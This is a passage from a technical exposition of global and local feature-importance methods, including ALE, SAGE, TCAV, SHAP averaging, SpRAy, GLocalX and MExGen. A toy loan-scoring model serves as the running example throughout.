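Partial dependence averages the changes in score, so the 20 points that high earners gain from self-employment cancel the 20 that low earners lose. Permutation importance squares each change before averaging, so gains and losses both add to the feature's importance.

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, describe the difference as one between main effects and total effects. A feature's main effect is what it does on average, whatever the other features are. Its total effect also includes its interactions, meaning the ways in which its influence depends on other features. If the features are independent, the formulas are:

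- main effect = Var( E[f(X) | Xⱼ] )
- total effect = E( Var[f(X) | X₋ⱼ] )

| | Income | Debt | Self-employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | +50 | −20 | 0 |
| Main effect | 625 | 100 | 0 |
| Total effect | 725 | 100 | 100 |
| Permutation importance | 1,450 | 200 | 200 |

For a feature that is as often 0 as 1, the main effect is the square of half the partial dependence. Permutation importance, as calculated here, is twice the total effect. Debt has the same main and total effect because it always subtracts 20 points. Income and self-employment each have a total effect 100 higher than their main effect, and this difference is the interaction between them.

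Both methods give correct results for self-employment because they measure different effects. Zhu and Apley want every importance measure to have both versions, so that a large gap between them can alert the user to an interaction. The user can then compute partial dependence for two features together. Self-employment lowers the mean score from 30 to 10 for low earners and raises it from 60 to 80 for high earners. Permutation importance alone wouldn't reveal this pattern, or even that debt lowers the score, because squaring removes the sign.

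### Correlated features and impossible inputs

Partial dependence and permutation importance both change one feature without changing the others, so when features are correlated they rely on impossible inputs, as LIME and SHAP do. Apley showed the problem with 200 cases in which two features were nearly equal and the right answer was x₁ + x₂². A decision tree learned the task well. But to find the average output at a low x₁, partial dependence combined the low x₁ with high values of x₂, where the tree had no data and its outputs were far too high. Apley then trained neural networks on 50 fresh versions of the data with random error added, and many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

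Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example for permutation importance in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*. The feature x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, both are unrelated to the right answer, and the model returns x₁ − x₂. On real data the model always returns 0, with a mean squared error of 1. Shuffling x₁ breaks the match and raises the error to 3. x₁ therefore gets an importance of 2, although it is unrelated to the answer and never affects a prediction on real data.

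One possible remedy is to average the model's outputs only over cases that really have the chosen value, but this mixes in the effects of correlated features. In Apley's example, cases with a high x₁ also have a high x₂, so the curve for x₁ would include much of the effect of x₂.

Apley's solution, accumulated local effects (ALE), averages small changes in the output instead:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals that contain about the same number of cases.
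2. For each case, run the model with the feature at the lower end of its interval and again at the upper end, and take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest, and shift the curve so that its mean is zero.

ALE changes each case only slightly, so the case stays realistic. The case's other features are the same in both model runs, so any separate contribution from them cancels. In Apley's example, the ALE curves came close to the true straight line for x₁ and the true quadratic curve for x₂. ALE also needs only two model runs per case, while a partial dependence curve with 50 points needs 50.

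Opposite effects can still cancel out in ALE. The loan model's features are independent, so ALE gives the same +50, −20 and 0 as partial dependence. Apley advises against reading a main effect on its own when interactions are strong.

Permutation importance also has a realistic version, which shuffles a feature only among cases that are similar in other respects. But if the other features nearly determine this one, shuffling hardly changes its values. Zhu and Apley show that in a linear model, when two features have correlation ρ, the importance of each is multiplied by 1 − ρ². At a correlation of 0.9, only 19 per cent is left, and a minor independent feature could rank above both. They propose a version of ALE that measures total effects without this shrinkage.

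Whether the shrinkage is a fault depends on the purpose. Ewald and colleagues recommend conditional shuffling to find out whether a feature adds information that the others lack. A hospital that wants to drop an expensive blood test needs to know this. But a score near zero could badly mislead someone who wants to know whether the model relies on the test.

### SAGE

Shuffling one feature at a time leaves all the others available to the model. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) to take every combination of features into account. SHAP divides up a single prediction, but SAGE divides up the model's predictive power, meaning the reduction in its error compared with always giving the mean prediction. For a set of features C,

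v(C) = error of the mean prediction − error when the model knows only the features in C

A feature's SAGE value is its Shapley value for v.

If the right answers are again the loan model's own scores, always predicting 45 has a mean squared error of 825, and knowing all three features reduces it to 0. Debt removes 100 of this error at any point in the order. Self-employment removes 100 if income is already known and nothing otherwise, an average of 50. Income removes 625 if it comes before self-employment and 725 if it comes after, an average of 675. The shares are 82 per cent for income, 12 for debt and 6 for self-employment. Self-employment now has half the importance of debt, because SAGE splits the interaction between income and self-employment, while permutation importance counts it in full for both.

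To test SAGE, Covert and colleagues retrained models on several thousand subsets of features and checked whether the total importance of the features in a subset predicted the new model's performance. On a bank marketing dataset the correlation was 0.994 for SAGE and 0.992 for permutation importance. On images of handwritten digits it was 0.487 and 0.486. Permutation importance, the simpler method, was therefore almost as good on this test. Removing one feature at a time and retraining did much worse on the digits, with a correlation of −0.45, because neighbouring pixels can make up for a missing one.

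SAGE can also find faults in data. When Covert and colleagues shifted the month by one in the bank data, the SAGE value for that feature fell sharply.

SAGE handles unknown features as SHAP does. Its definition averages over cases that match the known features, which can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Covert and colleagues' algorithm instead draws the unknown features independently, which brings back the impossible inputs. Sarpong and Commey also warn against using global Shapley scores to decide which features to keep. For example, two copies of an essential feature would split the credit, and a strict cut-off could remove both.

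### Surrogate trees and rule lists

A global surrogate approximates a model's overall behaviour, whereas LIME's surrogate approximates it only near one input. Schwalbe and Finzel call the global approach model induction, because it infers the surrogate from the original model's inputs and outputs. A program runs the original model on a large sample and trains a small decision tree or rule list to predict the model's outputs. The user should then check the surrogate's fidelity, which is the share of new cases on which it agrees with the original.

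For the lender's approval decisions, this procedure could produce the following rule list:

1. If income is low, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has no debts, approve.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant is self-employed, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

The rule list matches the model on all eight kinds of applicant. But it suggests that self-employment can only help, while in the model it lowers every low earner's score by 20 points. The rule list doesn't show this because the model refuses those applicants either way. If the lender lowered the approval threshold to 40, the model would approve low earners without debts only if they were not self-employed, and the rule list would not explain why.

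Shorter surrogates can contradict each other. "Approve everyone with a high income" matches the model on seven of the eight kinds of applicant, and so does "approve everyone with a high income and no debts". Only the second rule includes debt, and their equal fidelity gives no reason to prefer either.

Correlated features make the problem worse. Suppose every high earner in the lender's records owns a home and no low earner does. A surrogate that uses home ownership instead of income would have perfect fidelity on those records, even though the model doesn't use home ownership at all. Testing on more records with the same correlation wouldn't expose the error. The lender would have to test cases that break the correlation, such as high earners who rent.

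### Tests of human concepts

For image models, an importance score for each pixel position is of little use, because people want to know about things like stripes or faces. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) to measure how a concept chosen by the user influences a class of outputs. It requires access to the network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes on. To test whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras:

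1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs.
2. Run the network on both sets and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.
4. For each zebra photograph x, calculate whether a small step along v would raise the network's zebra score h. This sensitivity is S(x) = ∇h · v, with the gradient taken at the activations for x.
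5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

A score near 1 means stripes consistently push the network towards "zebra", and a score near 0.5 means they have no consistent effect. Even a random set of photographs produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the training 500 times with different random sets and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

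"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tested TCAV on networks trained on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with printed captions that were sometimes wrong. Testing the networks without the captions showed how much each one relied on the pictures, and the TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty people who were shown pixel attributions instead correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

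TCAV also helped explain errors in a network that graded eye disease in diabetics. The network often rated mild cases as moderate, and TCAV showed that a type of aneurysm typical of more serious cases was influencing its "mild" grade.

TCAV scores count only the direction of an effect, so a concept that slightly raises the output for every photograph scores 1. Opposite effects can also cancel. Applying the same count to self-employment in the loan formula would give exactly 0.5 over all applicants. Among approved applicants the score would be 1, because they all have high incomes.

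The scores can also be unstable. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that a user may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another because the runs use different random photographs. They proved that the vectors become more stable as the number of random examples grows, but the scores may not, because sensitivities near zero can keep changing sign. Averaging over several runs helps, but it doesn't solve the problem reported in *Explaining Explainability* (2024), where a concept had a positive influence at one layer of a network and a negative influence at the next.

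A more basic problem is that a network can encode a concept without using it. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without one artefact, the view through a microscope lens, and then audited it on images in which the artefact appeared mainly with melanoma. Two measures based on concept vectors gave the artefact substantial importance, although the classifier could not have learned to rely on it. Rane and colleagues' own method divides the variation in a layer's activations among all the concepts together. It attributed less than 1 per cent of the variation in the last two layers to the artefact. In classifiers that had learned to use the artefact, its share in the output layer reached 43 per cent.

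### Equally accurate models

Global importance scores, like SHAP scores, can differ between models that make the same predictions. If home ownership always matches income in the lender's records, one model could use income and another could use home ownership. Permutation importance would give income a score of 1,450 and home ownership a score of 0 in the first model, and the reverse in the second.

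Ewald and colleagues produced a milder case with simulated data. They trained a linear model and a random forest on the same examples, and each explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in the right answers. Two of the five features were unrelated to those answers and nearly identical to each other. The linear model added 0.36 times one and subtracted 0.36 times the other, which made almost no difference to its predictions on the original data. Permutation importance rated both features as relevant in the linear model but not in the random forest.

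Statisticians call the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) proposes studying all models of a given type whose expected error is within a small margin of a reference model's, and reporting the range of a feature's importance among them. If even the lowest value is high, every good model of that type relies heavily on the feature. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) represents each model by its importance scores for all features, which also shows whether models that rely less on one feature rely more on another.

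These ranges depend on the data and on which models the researcher considers. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compares sets that span several types of model with sets of decision trees. On one task that a neural network could solve perfectly, importance scores were consistent across the broader set, but some of the trees had negative scores for certain features. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) shows that existing measures of importance across good models can also be unstable.

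### What the model uses, what helps it and what matters in the world

"Importance" can refer to what a model uses, what makes it more accurate, or what matters in the world. The loan calculations treated the model's own scores as the right answers, which hid the difference between the first two. Suppose instead that the right answers follow 30 + 50I − 20D, so self-employment is irrelevant to how loans turn out. The model is then wrong by 10 points for every applicant.

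The model still uses employment status as much as before, and the mean squared change in its scores when that feature is shuffled is still 200. But every score is wrong by 10 points both before and after the shuffle, so the permutation importance, measured by error, is 0. The SAGE value is −50, because the model would be more accurate if it averaged over employment status instead of using it. The 200 is the relevant figure for an auditor looking for discrimination, and the −50 for an engineer trying to improve the model.

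Neither number shows which features matter in the world. Covert and colleagues distinguish how much a feature helps a particular model predict from how much it could help the best possible model. A feature may score zero because the model failed to learn how to use it. Ewald and colleagues stress that, even for an excellent model, no single score can show both whether a feature is associated with the answer on its own and whether it adds anything to the other features. They suggest training a model on the feature alone to test the association, and retraining without the feature to test what it adds.

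A feature can be important to a model's predictions without causing the outcome. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, complain that practitioners in government and public policy routinely read feature importance as causal structure. Zhu and Apley give scurvy as an example. A model trained on sailors' diets might correctly rate citrus as important for predicting who stays healthy, but boiled citrus juice failed to protect sailors because boiling destroys the vitamin C that prevents the disease.

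## Building a global picture from local explanations

Another way to understand a model as a whole is to explain many of its outputs one at a time and combine the results. A user can read a few well-chosen explanations, average thousands of them, sort them into groups or merge them into a short list of rules. All of these methods discard information. In the loan model, for example, the effect of self-employment changes sign with income, and averaging across applicants can hide that change.

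### Choosing a few explanations to read

Ribeiro and colleagues designed an algorithm called submodular pick for users who have time to read only a handful of LIME explanations. It looks for explanations that don't repeat each other and that together mention the most important features:

1. Run LIME on every case in a sample. Put the absolute weights in a table W, with a row for each case and a column for each feature.
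2. Give each feature j the importance Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ), so that a feature counts for more if it appears in many explanations.
3. Define the coverage of a set of cases as the total importance of the features that have a non-zero weight in at least one of their explanations.
4. Start with no cases, and keep adding the one that increases coverage most until the set is as large as the user wants.

Finding the best possible set is intractable for large samples. But a case adds less coverage when the set already includes its features. This property, called submodularity, guarantees that the step-by-step method reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible coverage.

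Ribeiro and colleagues tested the algorithm by asking people with no expertise in machine learning to compare two newsgroup classifiers, the original and a version trained with many misleading words removed. The original scored higher on the standard test, 94.0 per cent against 88.6, but lower on fresh web pages, 57.3 per cent against 69.0. After seeing explanations of six posts, participants were good at identifying the classifier that would do better in the real world. They did much better when submodular pick chose the posts than when the posts were chosen at random. In another experiment, participants deleted words that they thought the worse classifier should ignore. After three rounds, which took under 11 minutes in total, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages, and submodular pick again beat random choice.

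However, coverage ignores the sign of a weight. With the LIME settings that gave the refused applicant weights of +40, −20 and −10, all three features have non-zero weights for every applicant. A single explanation therefore achieves full coverage, and adding one from the other income group, where self-employment has the opposite effect, would not increase it. If the user limits LIME to two weights, all eight explanations include only income and debt.

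### The curves behind an average

A partial dependence curve is the average of local curves, one for each case. Each local curve, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, shows how the model's output for that case would change with the feature.

For self-employment, the curves of high earners rise from 70 to 90 or from 50 to 70, and those of low earners fall from 40 to 20 or from 20 to 0. The average of all the curves is flat at 45. A user who plots all the curves can see that the flat average is misleading, and can colour them by income to find out why.

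### Averaging attributions

SHAP values can be averaged too, if a program can compute enough of them. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, made this practical for models built from decision trees by introducing TreeSHAP. The usual summary is a feature's mean absolute SHAP value:

importance of feature j = (1/N) × Σ |φⱼ(x)|

where the sum runs over all N cases.

In the loan model, the SHAP value for income is 30 points up or down for the self-employed and 20 for everyone else, so the mean absolute value is 25. It is 10 for debt and 5 for self-employment. Without the absolute values, all three means would be 0, because SHAP measures each applicant against the average and the positive and negative values cancel. Taking absolute values prevents this but removes the direction of every effect.

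The mean absolute value can also be similar for a large, rare effect and a small, common one. If a feature added 50 points to the score of one applicant in a hundred, its mean absolute SHAP value would be about 1. A feature that moved everyone's score up or down by one point would get the same value.

In a model of mortality risk that Lundberg and colleagues trained on 14,407 people, some medical measurements had little importance on average but were extremely important for a few individuals. The rare large effects always raised the predicted risk, which the team took to mean that there are many ways to die unusually early but few to live unusually long. They recommend plotting each person's SHAP value as a dot instead of drawing one bar per feature.

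Plotting a feature's SHAP values against the feature's values can also reveal interactions. In the mortality data, people with the same blood pressure of 180 had different SHAP values for it, because the model treated high blood pressure as more serious in younger people. In the loan model, some self-employed applicants would have a SHAP value of +5 for employment status and others would have −5.

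Averages can also be useful for monitoring. Lundberg and colleagues applied SHAP to the error of a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take. When they deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data, the overall error didn't reveal the fault, but the SHAP values for one of the rooms changed visibly. The same method uncovered a real fault in the hospital's electronic records.

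### One decomposition behind both views

SHAP and partial dependence seem to answer different questions, but Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, derived both from the same set of terms. They write the model as a constant, plus a term for each feature, plus a term for each pair of features, and so on:

f(x) = m₀ + Σ mₖ(xₖ) + Σ mⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + …

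The constant m₀ is the model's average output over the data. A feature's own term is its partial dependence minus m₀. The term for a pair of features is their joint partial dependence minus m₀ and each feature's own term. For example, self-employed high earners have a mean score of 80. Subtracting 45 for the constant, 25 for high income and 0 for self-employment leaves a pair term of +10.

The whole loan model then becomes 45, plus or minus 25 for income, plus or minus 10 for debt, 0 for self-employment alone, and plus or minus 10 for income and self-employment together. The joint term is +10 for self-employed high earners and for low earners who are not self-employed, and −10 for everyone else. For the refused applicant the terms are:

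| Term | Value | Where partial dependence puts it | Where SHAP puts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 45 | In every curve | Starting point |
| Income | +25 | Income curve | Income |
| Debt | −10 | Debt curve | Debt |
| Self-employment | 0 | Self-employment curve | Self-employment |
| Income and self-employment together | −10 | Nowhere | −5 to each feature |

The terms add up to 50. The SHAP values are 25 − 5 = +20 for income, −10 for debt and 0 − 5 = −5 for employment status, the same as those from averaging over all orders. In general, the partial dependence of feature k is m₀ + mₖ, and its SHAP value is

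φₖ = mₖ + ½ Σ mⱼₖ + ⅓ (three-feature terms that include k) + …

so SHAP splits each joint term equally among the features in it.

Hiabu and colleagues use this to distinguish local from global explanations in an unusual way. They call the decomposition global because each term depends only on the features it names, and SHAP local because a feature's score can depend on all the others. In the decomposition, for example, everyone in debt has the same debt term of −10, but a high earner's SHAP value for income is +30 or +20, depending on employment status. In their view, a local explanation that lists every interaction is a global explanation.

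Merging the terms can hide an effect completely. Hiabu and colleagues give the example of the model x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, whose two features have a correlation of 0.3. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, the SHAP value of x₁ is zero because its own term contributes +0.4 and its half of the joint term contributes −0.4.

Mean absolute SHAP has the same weakness. Income's half of the joint term makes the absolute SHAP value for income 5 points larger for half the applicants and 5 points smaller for the rest, so the average stays at 25. Hiabu and colleagues suggest taking absolute values before adding the terms, which gives 30 for income, 10 for debt and 5 for self-employment. Reporting each term separately is clearer still, and gives 25 for income, 10 for debt, 0 for self-employment and 10 for income and self-employment together.

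They found a real case like self-employment in a model of bicycle rentals. Whether it was a working day had no effect on its own but interacted strongly with the time of day, since working days had more rentals in the morning and fewer around noon and at night.

The decomposition also lets us remove a feature from a trained model. Dropping both terms that involve self-employment turns the loan formula into 30 + 50I − 20D. In a simulation by Hiabu and colleagues, men earned 20 extra units of salary for being men and about 10 more for working longer hours. A model retrained without sex as an input still predicted a gap of 29.79, because it could use hours as a proxy for sex. Dropping the terms for sex from the original model reduced the gap to 10.57, close to the 10 or so units due to hours.

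*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) argues for computing the full decomposition because neither partial dependence nor SHAP captures the whole model. The number of possible terms doubles with every extra feature, so exact computation is practical only when the model combines a few features at a time, as many ensembles of shallow trees do. Like partial dependence, the terms rely on impossible inputs if the features are correlated.

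### Local and average scores inside a language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested how much information averaging loses in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of internal features (here 32,768), most of which are inactive at any moment. They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to recognise positive film reviews from these features, and computed SHAP values for both classifiers.

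To check the scores, they switched off internal features of GPT-2 one at a time while it processed each of 100 sentences. They measured how this changed the gap between the model's scores for "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. Then they calculated how well two kinds of SHAP score predicted the size and direction of the changes. Local scores came from the sentence itself, and average scores were signed means over 2,000 sentences. The rank correlations were:

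| | Linear: local | Linear: average | Network: local | Network: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, all tested features | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.35 | −0.22 |
| Size, active features only | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Direction, all tested features | 0.14 | −0.16 | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Direction, active features only | 0.14 | −0.31 | 0.09 | −0.44 |

When inactive features were included, local scores predicted which internal features mattered far better than average scores did. This was because many features with high average scores were inactive in any given sentence, and switching off an inactive feature does nothing. Among active features, local scores had no advantage for the linear classifier and did worse than average scores for the network. Under a different control, which adjusted for how strongly each feature was active, local scores still correlated weakly with the size of the effect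 (0.18 and 0.15).

Local scores still captured direction better than averaged scores when the analysis was restricted to active features. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction that local scores contain. However, the local correlations are weak, at 0.14 and 0.09.

The averaging method probably explains much of this result. For the linear classifier, the signed mean is a feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its mean activation in the 2,000 sentences and in 100 baseline sentences. Both sets were random samples from the same reviews, so the sign of that difference is largely due to chance. The signed means in the loan model are all zero for the same reason. The study is a good argument against using signed means to judge direction, but a partial dependence curve, which is also an average, correctly shows that debt lowers the loan score.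 Some of the mismatch may also arise because the SHAP values explained the two classifiers, while the test altered GPT-2 itself.

### Grouping similar explanations

Sorting explanations into groups avoids averaging over cases that the model handles differently. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, proposed Global Attribution Mapping, which works as follows:

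1. Take the absolute value of every attribution, and divide by the total so that each case's scores add up to 1.
2. Measure the distance between two cases by how differently they rank the features, with more weight on disagreements about important features.
3. Divide the cases into K groups, each represented by its most central member.
4. Report that member's scores as the explanation for its group, together with the group's size.

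They tested it on artificial data in which only feature A was informative for some cases and only feature B for the rest. When 2,000 cases were split evenly between the two, the method found groups of 953 and 1,047, and gave the informative feature at least 93 per cent of the importance in each. When A was informative for 75 per cent of the cases, its group contained 72 per cent.

The method would fail on the loan model. For all eight kinds of applicant, income has the largest absolute SHAP value, debt the second largest and employment status the third. The distance between any two applicants is therefore zero, and they form a single group. Lundberg and colleagues also clustered people by their explanations, but kept the signs. With signed SHAP values, the widest gap matches the division that makes the loan model simple, between high earners, whose income scores are +20 or +30, and low earners,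 whose scores are −20 or −30.

Grouping has been especially useful for finding shortcuts in image classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) named such shortcuts after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. They examined a classifier that recognised horses well on a standard set of 9,963 photographs. Its attributions for some photographs focused on a source tag in the corner, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Removing the tag greatly weakened the prediction, and adding it to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

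Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag by looking at individual attributions, but nobody can inspect thousands of them carefully, so they developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy computes an attribution map for every image with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the pixels. It then shrinks the maps to the same size, groups similar ones, and uses the gaps between groups to pick out the groups that a person should inspect.

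For the horse classifier, SpRAy found four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it relied on the source tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide ones in the other.

It also exposed a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps from all 20 image classes by eye. A neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make the pictures square, which was usually plain blue in aeroplane pictures. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tried SpRAy on handwritten digits after colouring half the zeros red. The method separated zeros that the model recognised by colour from those it recognised by shape.

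SpRAy can show that a model treats some images differently, but a person still has to work out what the images in each group have in common and whether that is a legitimate reason for the prediction. The Ferrari and padding experiments were needed to confirm that the suspicious patterns affected the outputs.

### Merging rules

Local explanations can also take the form of rules, such as "if income is high and the applicant has no debts, approve". Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, merge many such rules into a few that describe the whole model. Setzu, in *GLocalX and the Local to Global explanation paradigm*, explains the procedure:

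1. Sort the pairs of rules by similarity, and take the most similar pair.
2. If the rules agree on the output, join them. For example, ages 15 to 20 and ages 25 to 40 become ages 15 to 40.
3. If they disagree, cut one back so that they no longer overlap. For example, ages 30 to 40 and ages 20 to 35 become ages 30 to 40 and ages 20 to 30.
4. Keep the change if it improves a score that rewards agreement with the model and penalises complexity. Otherwise try the next pair.
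5. Stop when no merge helps, and filter the remaining rules.

Joining rules involves some guesswork. In the first example, neither original rule covered ages 20 to 25, so the new rule is reliable there only if the data contain enough people of those ages to test it.

Setzu compared the results with surrogates trained directly on the model's outputs:

| Method | Agreement with the model | Number of rules | Conditions per rule |
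|---|---|---|---|
| GLocalX | 85.1% | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| Pruned decision tree | 85.5% | 29.1 | 2.6 |
| Full decision tree | 87.5% | 1,036.5 | 6.6 |
| All local rules, unmerged | 76.8% | 2,660.2 | 4.1 |

GLocalX agreed with the model almost as often as the pruned tree did, with fewer than a third as many rules. Its rules were longer, so the difference in length was smaller, about 36 conditions in total against 77. The merged rules also agreed with the model more often than the full set of local rules did, probably because a rule that is right near one case can be wrong elsewhere.

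A global explanation still depends on the local explanations used to build it, and local methods often disagree. *CFIRE* (2025) extracts rules from local attributions and limits each rule to the features they mark as important. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) applies the local-to-global approach to language models that evaluate text. Its local rules list the concepts that supported or counted against a verdict, and an algorithm combines and checks these rules to produce a global explanation.

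### Whether local or global explanations are harder to compute

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) proved in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that whether explaining one decision is easier than explaining all of them depends on the type of model. They studied explanations that come with a guarantee. A set of features is sufficient for one decision if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. The set is globally sufficient if knowing its values settles the decision for every possible input.

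For the refused loan applicant, being in debt and not being self-employed are together sufficient, because the lender would refuse such a person at any income. An applicant who also has a low income has two separate sufficient explanations, since low income is sufficient by itself. Globally, only the full set of three features is sufficient.

Bassan and colleagues considered how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient set. "Easy" in the following table means that the time required grows manageably with the size of the problem. "Hard" means that, on standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, no method can avoid an explosion in the worst case:

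| Model | One decision | All decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Easy | Hard |
| Decision tree | Hard | Easy |
| Neural network | Harder still | Hard |

To explain one decision by a linear model, a program can rank the features by how strongly they support the decision, then keep the strongest ones, stopping when the remaining features can't change it. To explain all of the model's decisions, the program has to determine whether a feature with a small weight could ever change one. That may require searching an enormous number of combinations of the other features.

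For trees and neural networks, by contrast, the smallest explanation is harder to find for a single decision than for the whole model. A single decision can have exponentially many minimal explanations, and the program must find the smallest. The whole model has only one minimal explanation, which consists of every feature that can change at least one decision by itself, so a program can discard unnecessary features in any order and always reach the same answer.

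Bassan and colleagues also proved that this global set is the smallest one that shares at least one feature with every local counterfactual, meaning every set of features whose values could be changed to reverse a decision. Changing debt alone or employment status alone would reverse the decision on the refused applicant, and changing income alone would reverse the decision on a low earner who has no debts and is not self-employed. The global set must therefore include all three features.

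The pattern also depends on the question. With yes-or-no features, one extra run of a neural network shows whether changing one feature would reverse one decision, but finding out whether it would reverse every decision is hard. These are worst-case results that treat every combination of feature values as a possible input, including those that never occur. To find the global set in practice, Bassan and colleagues suggest using software that verifies properties of neural networks. The number of checks would grow only in proportion to the number of features, although each check could be slow.

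## Explaining text-generating models from the outside

The methods described so far all explain a number, such as a loan score or the probability of a label, but an LLM usually produces text. Suppose the lender gives an LLM an applicant's file, and the LLM writes a letter refusing the loan. A program can still remove parts of the file and check how the letter changes, as LIME and SHAP do with other inputs and outputs. But someone first has to decide how to turn a change in the letter into a number, how large the removed parts should be, and how many times to run the model.

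### Turning text into a number

The usual choice is the probability of the original answer. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, average its logarithm over the pieces of the answer:

S(x) = (1/ℓ) × Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

where x is the altered input, y is the original answer and ℓ is the number of pieces in it. The model doesn't have to write anything new. The program only calculates how likely it would be to write the same answer again.

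Some companies provide only the text of an answer and not the probabilities. The program can then have the model write a new answer for each altered input and measure how similar it is to the original answer. To do this, it can compare embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), match each word with the closest word in the other text, or use another model to judge whether one text implies the other. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) instead obtains probabilities from an open model used in place of the closed one, so the quality of the explanation depends on how closely the two models resemble each other.

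The choice of measure affects which parts of the input seem important. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues explained the same summaries with different measures, the importance scores based on probability had rank correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58 with those based on similarity. They recommend probability where it is available, because scores based on it also performed well in tests that used the other measures.

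However, a letter's probability depends on its exact wording. If the refusal letter mentions the applicant's name, removing the name from the file makes that letter much less likely, even if the model would still refuse the loan. Similarity can miss a change in the decision, since two letters that differ only in the word "approve" or "refuse" may count as nearly identical. If the lender only wants to explain the decision, it would do better to measure the probability of a refusal.

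### How MExGen works

Monteiro Paes and colleagues' method, MExGen, adapts LIME and SHAP to long inputs by starting with large units and dividing only the important ones:

1. Split the input into units such as paragraphs or sentences, and exclude anything that isn't of interest, such as punctuation or the user's question.
2. Delete some of the units, run the model on what remains, and turn the result into a number. Repeat with other deletions.
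3. Calculate a score for each unit from these numbers.
4. Split the highest-scoring units into phrases or words, leave the others whole, and repeat steps 2 and 3.

For example, a model is given a text that says Beyoncé is an American singer and, in the second sentence, "Born and raised in Houston". It is asked where she was born. With that phrase intact, it answers that she was born and raised in Houston, and the similarity to the original answer is 1. Without "and raised", it answers that she was born in Houston, which scores 0.4. Without the second sentence, it answers that the information is not in the context, which scores 0.01.

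Step 3 has three versions. Leave-one-out deletes each unit in turn and records how far the number falls. C-LIME fits a linear formula, as LIME does, but deletes at most two or three units at a time. It uses about five or ten runs per unit, whereas LIME by default uses thousands of runs regardless of length. L-SHAP calculates Shapley-style averages, but only over combinations of neighbouring units.

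To evaluate MExGen, Monteiro Paes and colleagues deleted the units in order of importance until a fifth of the text was gone, and measured how much the output changed. A larger area under the resulting curve means that the method found the influential units sooner. For Llama-3-8B, a small open model, the areas were:

| Task | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
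| Summarising, XSUM news articles | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| Summarising, CNN/Daily Mail articles | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| Answering questions, SQuAD | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

All three versions of MExGen beat PartitionSHAP, an existing version of SHAP for long texts, in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. The leave-one-out version was never more than about 10 per cent behind the best, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the more elaborate calculations.

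They also showed explanations to 88 machine-learning practitioners, who preferred scores based on word-matching similarity to scores based on probability by 64 per cent to 31. This preference is evidence that the similarity-based explanations are more plausible to people, but not that they are more faithful to the model.

### MExGen against the models' own rankings

Monteiro Paes and colleagues then asked two models to explain their own summaries. They numbered the sentences and phrases of each article, gave the model its summary, and asked it to list the units that had mattered most. They scored these lists with the same deletion test:

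| Model and articles | Measure | C-LIME | Model's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3-8B, XSUM | Probability | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| Granite-3.3-8B, XSUM | Similarity | 15.4 | 12.4 |
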